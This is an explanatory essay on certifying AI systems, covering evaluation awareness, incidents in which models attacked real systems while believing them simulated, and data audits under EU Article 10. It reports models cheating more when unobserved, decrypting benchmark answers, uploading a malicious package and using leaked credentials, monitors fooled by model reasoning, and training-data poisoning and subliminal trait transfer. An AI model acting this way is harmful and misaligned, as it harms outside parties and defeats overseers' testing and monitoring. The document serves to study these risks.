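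Cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this suspicion's effect on behavior. In the equation, the 43% is evidence about t, the share of tests that the model treats as tests. It doesn't give u, the corresponding share in deployment, or the difference between b and g. A high t would be harmless if Claude behaved the same way whether or not it thought it was in a test, as Anthropic asks it to in its published principles.

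*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a rare attempt to measure the difference. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stronger safeguards against misuse (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The test was a honeypot, a task that offers an easy chance to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agents' behavior. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%.

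If the difference between b and g were 27 percentage points, and the model suspected a test in 90% of tests and 10% of real cases, it would cheat about 22 points more often in deployment. The true difference could be larger, because the model may already have suspected a test in some of the runs without the extra line. But the findings come from a single honeypot and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. Fable 5.2 still cheated in a separate task with an exploitable flaw that nobody had planted as bait.

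A test can also fail to measure skill if the model recognizes it. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs in which the model identified the benchmark and decrypted the answers. A score obtained this way is weak evidence of how well the model searches.

### Real systems mistaken for simulations

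The usual worry is that a model behaves well because it suspects a test. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, models did real damage while their reasoning mostly described the targets as part of an exercise. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve hidden text. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected.

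The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's live database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of Mythos 5, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment about roughly 1% of the evidence.

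Anthropic then replayed parts of the transcript with altered evidence. When it added stronger signs of a real network just before the model committed to the upload, the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it went on to act outside the exercise stayed near 45%, so what this model said about its surroundings was a poor guide to what it would do. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route to the upload, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

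In another incident, an internal research model deliberated for about 50,000 tokens and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It broke into several outside systems before it recognized a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so its stopping was partly luck. In a different incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack, so a better ability to tell tests from reality would not have helped. The misconfiguration does not fully explain the models' behavior either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorized actions.

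Anthropic's testing had given no warning of misbehavior this severe. None of its tests had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs of whether the setting was real or simulated. In a later card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents.

Anthropic also rebuilt the scenario as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates don't transfer to deployment, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke harm. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning also correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. The simulation therefore measured g, the failure rate on cases the model treats as tests. Measuring b would have required a simulation that the model treated as real.

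### What better tests could certify

Most proposed remedies try to make tests more realistic, which lowers t. This could in principle support a certificate. If the best possible method distinguishes test cases from deployment cases with accuracy a, then by the discrepancy formula the model's failure rates in testing and deployment differ by at most 2a − 1, as long as the same input has the same chance of failure in both.

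If the best possible classifier can tell tests from deployment 55% of the time, the model's failure rates in the two settings can differ by up to ten percentage points. That might be acceptable for spelling mistakes. Ruling out a gap larger than one catastrophic failure in 10,000 cases would require the best classifier to be right no more than 50.005% of the time. A certifier can't establish this by trying a few classifiers, since the model may pick up a cue that they all miss. Anthropic's automated auditor plays the human users in its simulations, and Anthropic acknowledges that messages that read as machine-written can reveal that the model is being tested.

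Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, suggests filtering descriptions of tests and oversight methods out of training data. This might make tests harder for models to recognize, but Cam's case for filtering so far rests mainly on intuition and conceptual argument.

*Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) proposes raising u by making real deployments resemble safety tests, so that a model that misbehaves only when it is sure it is deployed never becomes sure. This should help if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. The 2026 incidents point to a serious danger, because in them the idea that everything was simulated served as a reason to go ahead. For a model that reasons this way, b is lower than g, and making it doubt that it is deployed would increase the harm.

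Testing on cases drawn from real use is the most direct way to avoid the problem of models recognizing tests. A developer can record everything a deployed model does and later pick cases at random for review. The model can't behave differently on the chosen cases, because nobody has chosen them when it acts. If reviewers examine 10,000 independent cases and find no failures, the earlier bound of 0.03% on the failure rate holds for that period, whatever conditions the model's behavior depends on. This method applies Neyman's random sampling to model behavior and needs no assumption about the training data.

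The reviewers have to recognize failures. If they miss half of them, the bound doubles to 0.06%. Anthropic checked the transcripts with monitors that read the models' reasoning. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The records also have to be complete. For its first report, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, but it overlooked a set of runs with internet access that included the fourth incident.

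A certificate of this kind also covers only a past period and one version of the model. If the model's behavior depends on the year, the certificate could become worthless in January. To test a new version before release, a developer can replay old requests to it. This works well for questions that take one answer. In a long task, the new model soon takes actions that differ from those in the record, so someone has to simulate how websites and other systems would respond. The simulation brings back cues that the model is being tested, which the use of real requests had removed.

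Evidence from inside the model could reveal a condition that no test has triggered. In its written reasoning for 234 actions, Mythos 5 called the environment simulated. For 44 of those actions, a tool that translates the model's internal activity into text produced signs of "this is real." Anthropic treats this as only weak evidence because the tool can make things up. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic has also studied what happens when it suppresses the internal signs of test awareness. Running the same tests with and without suppression estimates the difference between b and g, provided that the suppression removes all of the model's suspicion that it is being tested and changes nothing else.

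To certify a failure rate, such a tool would need a known error rate. Researchers can estimate part of that error rate by testing the tool on models with installed conditions, like those Barzdukas and colleagues built, because they know what it should find. If the tool found the condition in all 300 such models tested, researchers could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of similar conditions. Applying that figure to a model whose conditions arose by accident assumes that the installed conditions are representative of the accidental ones.

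## Audits and laws that check the data

Regulators rarely examine a model's internals, but they can ask where its data came from. Rules for high-risk uses of AI increasingly require developers to show that their data are representative. One way to show this is a data audit, which examines the dataset instead of testing the model trained on it. An auditor can finish one before any model exists, while the developer still has time to collect more data. But the audit covers only the dataset, so drawing a conclusion about the model from a pass requires several more assumptions.

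### What Article 10 requires

The EU's AI Act imposes extensive duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or identify people from their faces. *Article 10*, in the European Commission's published version consolidated to July 2026, requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible, given the system's intended purpose. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the people the system will be used on and, as far as that purpose requires, reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioral or functional setting of use. Providers must state what they assume the data measure and represent, look for harmful biases, and identify gaps.

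Article 10's requirement is closest to "good enough for a purpose" among Kruskal and Mosteller's nine senses of "representative". The article doesn't specify whether a provider should aim for a miniature of the population or for coverage, or how close is sufficient. No large dataset is free of errors, but the Commission's nonbinding summary drops the article's qualifiers and asks for datasets that are "relevant, representative, and free of errors".

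The recitals of an EU law explain its purpose. Under Recital 67, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, high-quality data plays "a vital role" in making a system perform "as intended and safely" and in preventing discrimination, which is weaker than a guarantee. The recital also lets providers rely on third parties that sell certified compliance services, including checks of data governance and dataset integrity. A customer could easily mistake such a certificate for one that covers the system itself.

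Article 10 allows a combination of datasets to have the required properties even if no single dataset does, which is looser than a certifier would want. Suppose that 80% of a hospital's patients are under 65, and a developer trains a model on 8,000 of them and tests it on 2,000 older patients. The combined data match the hospital's age split, but the test set contains nobody under 65, so the developer can't use it to estimate the error rate for most patients. A regulator would probably object to this on other grounds, but the example shows why a test set has to be representative by itself.

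Auditors also need to know who is in the data. A provider can't count the people in its data who belong to an ethnic group or have a disability without processing sensitive personal data, which EU law generally restricts. The AI Act's new Article 4a, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, permits this processing where it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It replaces a similar permission in Article 10 and extends it to other companies, including those that use high-risk systems they didn't build.

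### Late dates and missing standards

Article 10 does not bind anyone yet. An amendment the Commission proposed in 2025 became law in July 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

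Missing standards were one reason for the delay. If a provider follows a harmonized standard, one whose reference the EU has officially published, the law presumes that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission requested these standards in May 2023, and the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a draft could skip its final vote after a positive consultation, with comments held over for the next version. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, counts 18 published AI standards and 35 under development. In late November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)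 called for more openness in how the standards bodies work.

The standard that matters most here is still a draft. The project page *Artificial Intelligence*, from Germany's standards body DIN, says it defines metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. James Davenport, who convenes the working group, outlined the draft in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025). The draft had sections on raw data, labels, maintenance and the independence of test data. In a companion standard on bias, the entry on how to measure it was marked "help welcomed". Until these standards are finished, each provider has to decide what "sufficiently representative" means and be ready to defend that decision.

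### Medical devices and aircraft

*Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published in 2021 with its Canadian and British counterparts, lists ten principles. One is that the relevant characteristics of the intended patients, such as age, sex and race, should be sufficiently represented in samples of adequate size, so that results can reasonably generalize to those patients. The same principle covers how the device will be used and the measurements it will receive. A sepsis model should therefore have data from the kinds of laboratory equipment whose results it will receive, as well as from the right mix of people. Other principles call for independent test data, tests under clinically relevant conditions, and monitoring after release. The principles are not binding, but the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled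 devices also asks manufacturers for evidence on how their data represent the intended patients.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach to machine learning "learning assurance", a set of planned steps to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the resulting model performs and generalizes as required. The developer first defines an operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is designed to function. For a camera that helps a pilot line up with a runway, these might include daylight, visibility above five kilometers, and a certain range of approach angles. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning distinguishes two properties of the data that other rules tend to merge. Data are representative if their key characteristics are distributed as they will be in operation, and complete if they sufficiently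 cover the whole domain.

| Rule | What the data must do | Sense of "representative" |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Suit the intended purpose, people and setting | Good enough for a purpose |
| FDA principles | Include enough patients with each relevant characteristic for results to generalize | Coverage, in order to permit good estimation |
| EASA, "representative" | Match the distribution of key characteristics in operation | Miniature |
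| EASA, "complete" | Cover the operating domain | Coverage |

None of these definitions requires the random draw from the deployment distribution that a bound depends on.

An operating domain solves part of the problem of unknown deployment, because the developer makes a claim only for use within its limits. The domain fixes the support of the deployment distribution but not how often each condition occurs, and an average error rate depends on those frequencies. Suppose the runway camera's domain has five conditions, each divided into ten ranges. An auditor can check that the data include all 100,000 combinations, but can't tell from the domain whether one flight in ten or one in ten thousand will land in the rain at dusk.

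The domain also covers only the conditions someone listed, so every flight may still be inside the written limits even if a new kind of runway marking appears.

In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) consider the limits of this approach. They work mostly for aircraft, railway and car companies, where a certificate has to support decisions about people's lives. One of their examples is a set of nearly 90,000 mammograms taken with calibrated equipment. The images all show the same part of the body and vary mostly with factors such as age, genetics and body size, so a developer can take these into account when sampling. They think trying to do the same for a camera that identifies objects in an open environment is futile unless the developer severely restricts the domain. They conclude that, for images in general, an auditor can't guarantee in advance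 that the data are representative but can detect some cases where they aren't.

They also disagreed about which data the requirement should cover. One proposal, which they call "very controversial" within their group, was to require representativeness only of the test data. This proposal has statistical support, since a bound from a held-out sample holds however the developer chose the training data. The practical objections were that developers might discover too late that their training data were weak, which would raise costs, and that the process would lose one layer of checking. Both are good reasons to audit training data, but the audit still wouldn't provide evidence of a failure rate.

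### A face dataset, from labels to verdict

In *Fairness is in the details*, Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025) designed an audit for collections of face images. They offer it as a first tool for companies that will have to certify their training data under the AI Act. They tried it on two collections. One contains 10,000 artificial faces from a commercial generator set to produce nearly equal numbers from four ethnic groups. The other is a random sample of 1,500 images from CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 celebrity photographs.

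The audit has four steps:

1. Choose the attributes. Lafargue and colleagues used gender, age and skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to describe how skin reacts to sunlight.
2. Label a few hundred images by hand and use neural networks to label the rest. Three people labeled skin type and gender by majority vote. They could hardly tell two of the six skin types apart, so the researchers merged them.
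3. Compare the dataset with a reference. A parity test compares gender with an even split, and age and skin type with their distribution in the world's population. An equal representation test checks whether men and women in the dataset have the same mix of ages and skin types.
4. Apply three statistical tests to each comparison, and report a mismatch if at least two of them find one.

Both datasets failed in many ways. The artificial faces did not match the world's population in gender, age or skin type overall, although their makers had aimed for diversity. Among these faces, women were 1.37 times as likely as men to have the lightest skin type, and men were 1.41 times as likely as women to have the darkest. In the celebrity sample, 73% of the women were in their twenties, compared with 36% of the men, which would matter to a developer planning to train a system for estimating age.

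The networks that label the images make mistakes, and Lafargue and colleagues adjust for this. Their skin-type network was right 76% of the time on the artificial faces and at most 65% of the time on the celebrities. In the parity test, they replace a share of the automatic labels equal to the error rate with random draws from the reference distribution. Suppose a group makes up 4% of the labels and 12% of the world's population, and the network is right about that group 76% of the time. The adjusted share is

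0.76 × 4% + 0.24 × 12% = 5.9%

so the gap shrinks from 8 points to about 6. The adjustment prevents labeling errors from causing false alarms, but it also makes the test easier to pass when the labels are worse. Across 135 parity tests, the number of passes rose from 6 to 20. Lafargue and colleagues acknowledge that their equal representation test tends to accept a match too readily, and explain that they would rather encourage companies to use the tool than catch every imbalance. That makes a failure informative and a pass much less so.

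Statistical tests like these have another weakness as pass marks. They measure how sure we can be of a difference, not how large it is, so a company could improve its chances of passing by submitting less data. At the usual 5% level, a dataset with 5,100 women among 10,000 faces fails a test for an even split, while one with 59 women among 100 faces passes.

The choice of reference population is harder to defend. Article 10 requires data to suit an intended purpose, but this audit doesn't specify one. It compares faces with the world's population, where the lightest skin type accounts for perhaps 2 to 5% of people, mainly in northern Europe. A dataset could pass the audit and still have the wrong mix of faces for a system used in Finnish airports. The audit also uses no models except to label the images, so it produces no error rate for any task.

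### What practitioners say about the work

In *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, Wang, Groth and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people in the EU who build machine learning systems or check their compliance. Many of them treated data protection law as routine but knew much less about the AI Act. They struggled to turn general legal principles into daily engineering tasks and to reconstruct what had happened to the data. One said they would have to "chase down five different teams and seven different tools" to retrace a dataset's full history. Another could show what the team had tested last month, but not every step of the pipeline.

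Much of the evidence that auditors receive is therefore written afterwards. One bank employee spent weeks each year on a 200-page compliance report, and others described documents that no longer matched the system. None of the organizations had a unified set of bias-checking tools that would meet Article 10. Some interviewees had found models that did well on average but much worse for particular groups, and had trouble getting time to fix them because the business wanted the model live. A compliance specialist said that after the first legal approval, teams felt "free to do whatever we want" until the next major review.

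The accounts Wang and colleagues heard show how an audit can be accurate about a dataset and still have little connection to the system in use. The team may have changed the data after the audit, or the auditors may have examined a description of the data written months after training. But Wang and colleagues didn't observe the work themselves, and a sample of fourteen volunteers, mostly from large companies, can't establish how common these problems are.

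Companies that build on another company's model can provide less evidence about its training data. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with an Italian bank on a hypothetical system that reads résumés and ranks applicants using a supplier's general-purpose language model. The company that builds the recruitment system is responsible for its compliance, but it may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the supplier. It can audit its own résumés thoroughly and still learn little about the data used to train the model.

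### From "the data passed" to "the model will behave"

To get from a passed audit to a claim about behavior, someone has to accept all of the following premises:

1. The auditors measured the chosen attributes correctly.
2. They compared the data with the population that the model will serve.
3. The chosen attributes include everything that affects the model's errors.
4. Training on such data produces a model that rarely fails.
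5. The population and the correct answers stay the same after release.

Auditors can test whether they measured the attributes correctly by checking a random sample of labels by hand, as Lafargue and colleagues did.

Auditors often cannot compare a dataset with the right population. Delseny and colleagues point out that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. A hospital may have records of its patients' ages, but nobody knows the distribution of questions that people will ask a new chatbot. When the distribution is unknown, auditors tend to use whatever reference is available, such as the world's population or last year's users, and their verdict applies only to that reference.

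Even when the reference population is right, the argument fails if the data differ from it on an unmeasured attribute that affects the error rate. Suppose that a face recognition dataset matches an airport's passengers on gender, age and skin type, but only 5% of its photographs were taken in poor light. If the model errs on 2% of well-lit faces and 20% of poorly lit ones, its error rate on the dataset is 2.9%. If half of the airport's cameras are in poor light, its error rate there is 11%. Adding lighting to the list of matched attributes would fix this case, but Meng's identity implies that a complete list would depend on the model's errors.

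An audit that checks only who appears in the data can also miss incorrect labels. If the names attached to the same photographs were shuffled, the proportions of men and women, old and young people, and light-skinned and dark-skinned people would stay the same. An audit of those attributes would therefore give the same result, although the data would now be useless for recognizing anyone. The shuffled data would not meet Article 10, which also requires labels to be as free of errors as possible.

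More fundamentally, an audit of the data cannot certify the model, because the audit's verdict depends only on the dataset, while the model also depends on how the developer trains it. One developer can use the audited data to train a classifier carefully, and another can use the same data and produce a program that always answers "no". Any error rate that the verdict guaranteed would have to hold for both. This resembles the two-worlds argument, with two training methods in place of two sets of correct answers. A rule that also fixed the training method would exclude the program that always answers "no", but it would still allow the differences that D'Amour and colleagues found between models that differed only in their random seed.

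An audit describes data that already exist, so it can't reveal later changes in patients, equipment or definitions. Its findings can become outdated without any visible sign.

### Harmless-looking data

All of these gaps concern things an auditor might have measured. But two findings from 2025 show that data can change a model's behavior even when a close reader finds nothing suspicious in the data.

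Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a language model to be fond of owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that was not a plain list of numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. This training data never mentioned owls, but the second model named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another version, the first model had been trained on insecure code, which makes models misaligned in general. The researchers also filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The second model still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of a set of open questions, while the original model gave none.

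The effect mostly disappeared when the two models did not share the same starting point, which suggests that the numbers carry no hidden message that any reader could decode. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why the starting point matters. Suppose a teacher and a student begin with identical parameters, and a small amount of training moves the teacher's parameters in a direction u. Let J describe how each output changes when each parameter changes slightly. On any inputs at all, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by an amount proportional to Ju. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move in the direction JᵀJu. To see whether this brings it closer to the teacher, multiply the two directions together:

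u · JᵀJu = |Ju|² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's direction, whatever the inputs are about. If u was the direction that increased the teacher's preference for owls, then to a first approximation the student's step increases its own preference for owls or leaves it unchanged. The theorem covers only small steps, but the experiments show the effect can persist through ordinary training.

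The lists could match any reference distribution of lists, so a representativeness audit would not reveal the trait. The researchers also had language models inspect the data, and they failed to detect it. A record of which model wrote the data would have helped.

The other finding, from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), is that about 250 documents planted in the training text were enough to make a language model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. This held for models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. Many people would have expected the largest model to need far more planted documents. The behavior was deliberately harmless, and the study leaves open whether the same holds for much larger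 models or more damaging behavior.

An audit of proportions can hardly detect so few planted documents. In a collection of 250 million documents, 250 planted ones make up one in a million, so they can't change the measured share of any language, topic or group by more than 0.0001 percentage points. An inspector who read 10,000 documents at random would have a 1% chance of seeing a planted one. To have a 95% chance, the inspector would need to read about three million, and would still have to recognize a planted document. Testing the finished model on ordinary cases would also miss the problem, because the phrase hardly ever occurs in them.

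### What data duties are good for

These laws do not treat data as sufficient, so it would be unfair to criticize their data requirements for not being enough on their own. Article 10 is one of seven articles with technical requirements for high-risk systems. The others cover risk management, documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 9 requires providers to test their systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and other articles require monitoring after release. The FDA's principles similarly combine data, testing and monitoring.

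*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns these duties into a list of checks on the data, the model, the company's processes and the final product. The robustness checks include stress tests, attacks by friendly testers, and monitoring for shifts in the inputs. A reviewer could carry out some of these checks without learning how the system behaves. For example, they could confirm that a company has a way to detect shifts without finding out what it detected. The provider also sets its own thresholds, and for some high-risk systems it assesses its own compliance.

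Duties to check data work best when someone already knows what to look for. Matuszczyk, Barnes and colleagues (2025) found in *From Bias to Accountability* that around 92% of the datasets in INSPIRE, the EU's shared collection of geographical data, come from German sources. This gives a developer who trains a model on the collection a reason to test it in Portugal, for example, although, as they note, it doesn't prove that the model would do badly there. Counting sources costs far less than discovering such a problem after release.

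Asking where data came from can also reveal risks that inspecting the data, such as by counting ages and skin types, can't. Article 10's data management requirements cover where the data came from, and the draft data standard has sections on poisoned data and labels. If the records show that a model wrote part of the training data, a developer can check whether that model shares a starting point with the new one and whether anyone had found it to be misaligned. If the records show that anyone on the internet could have contributed, the developer knows that some documents may have been planted.

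Article 10 is most useful to a certifier where it applies to test data. Auditors check the assumptions behind a measured error rate when they examine how the test cases were chosen, whether any leaked into training, and who decided the correct answers. Such an audit supports a test of the model's behavior instead of replacing it.

### What an auditor can defensibly state

A defensible audit statement would make claims that another auditor could check with the same data. For a sepsis model, it might include the following:

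- **Data and reference:** The auditors compared version 3 of the training data, with 40,000 charts from two hospitals, with all of the 2025 admissions at a third hospital.
- **Result:** The shares of each age group, sex and route of admission differed by at most two percentage points.
- **Labels:** Clinicians reviewed 400 randomly chosen charts and disagreed with 12 of the labels, so at 95% confidence they would disagree with fewer than 5% of all labels.
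- **Origin:** All charts came from hospital records, and no model generated or labeled any of them.
- **Limits:** The auditors did not compare laboratory equipment or how early doctors order antibiotics. The comparison does not cover admissions after 2025.

The statement doesn't include an error rate for the model, because the audit didn't measure one. To get one, the hospital needs a second statement, based on the model's answers for a random sample of its own patients. The audit can still make that test more useful. If the data matched well but the model missed many cases of sepsis, for example, the hospital can start looking for the cause in the list of things the auditors did not compare.
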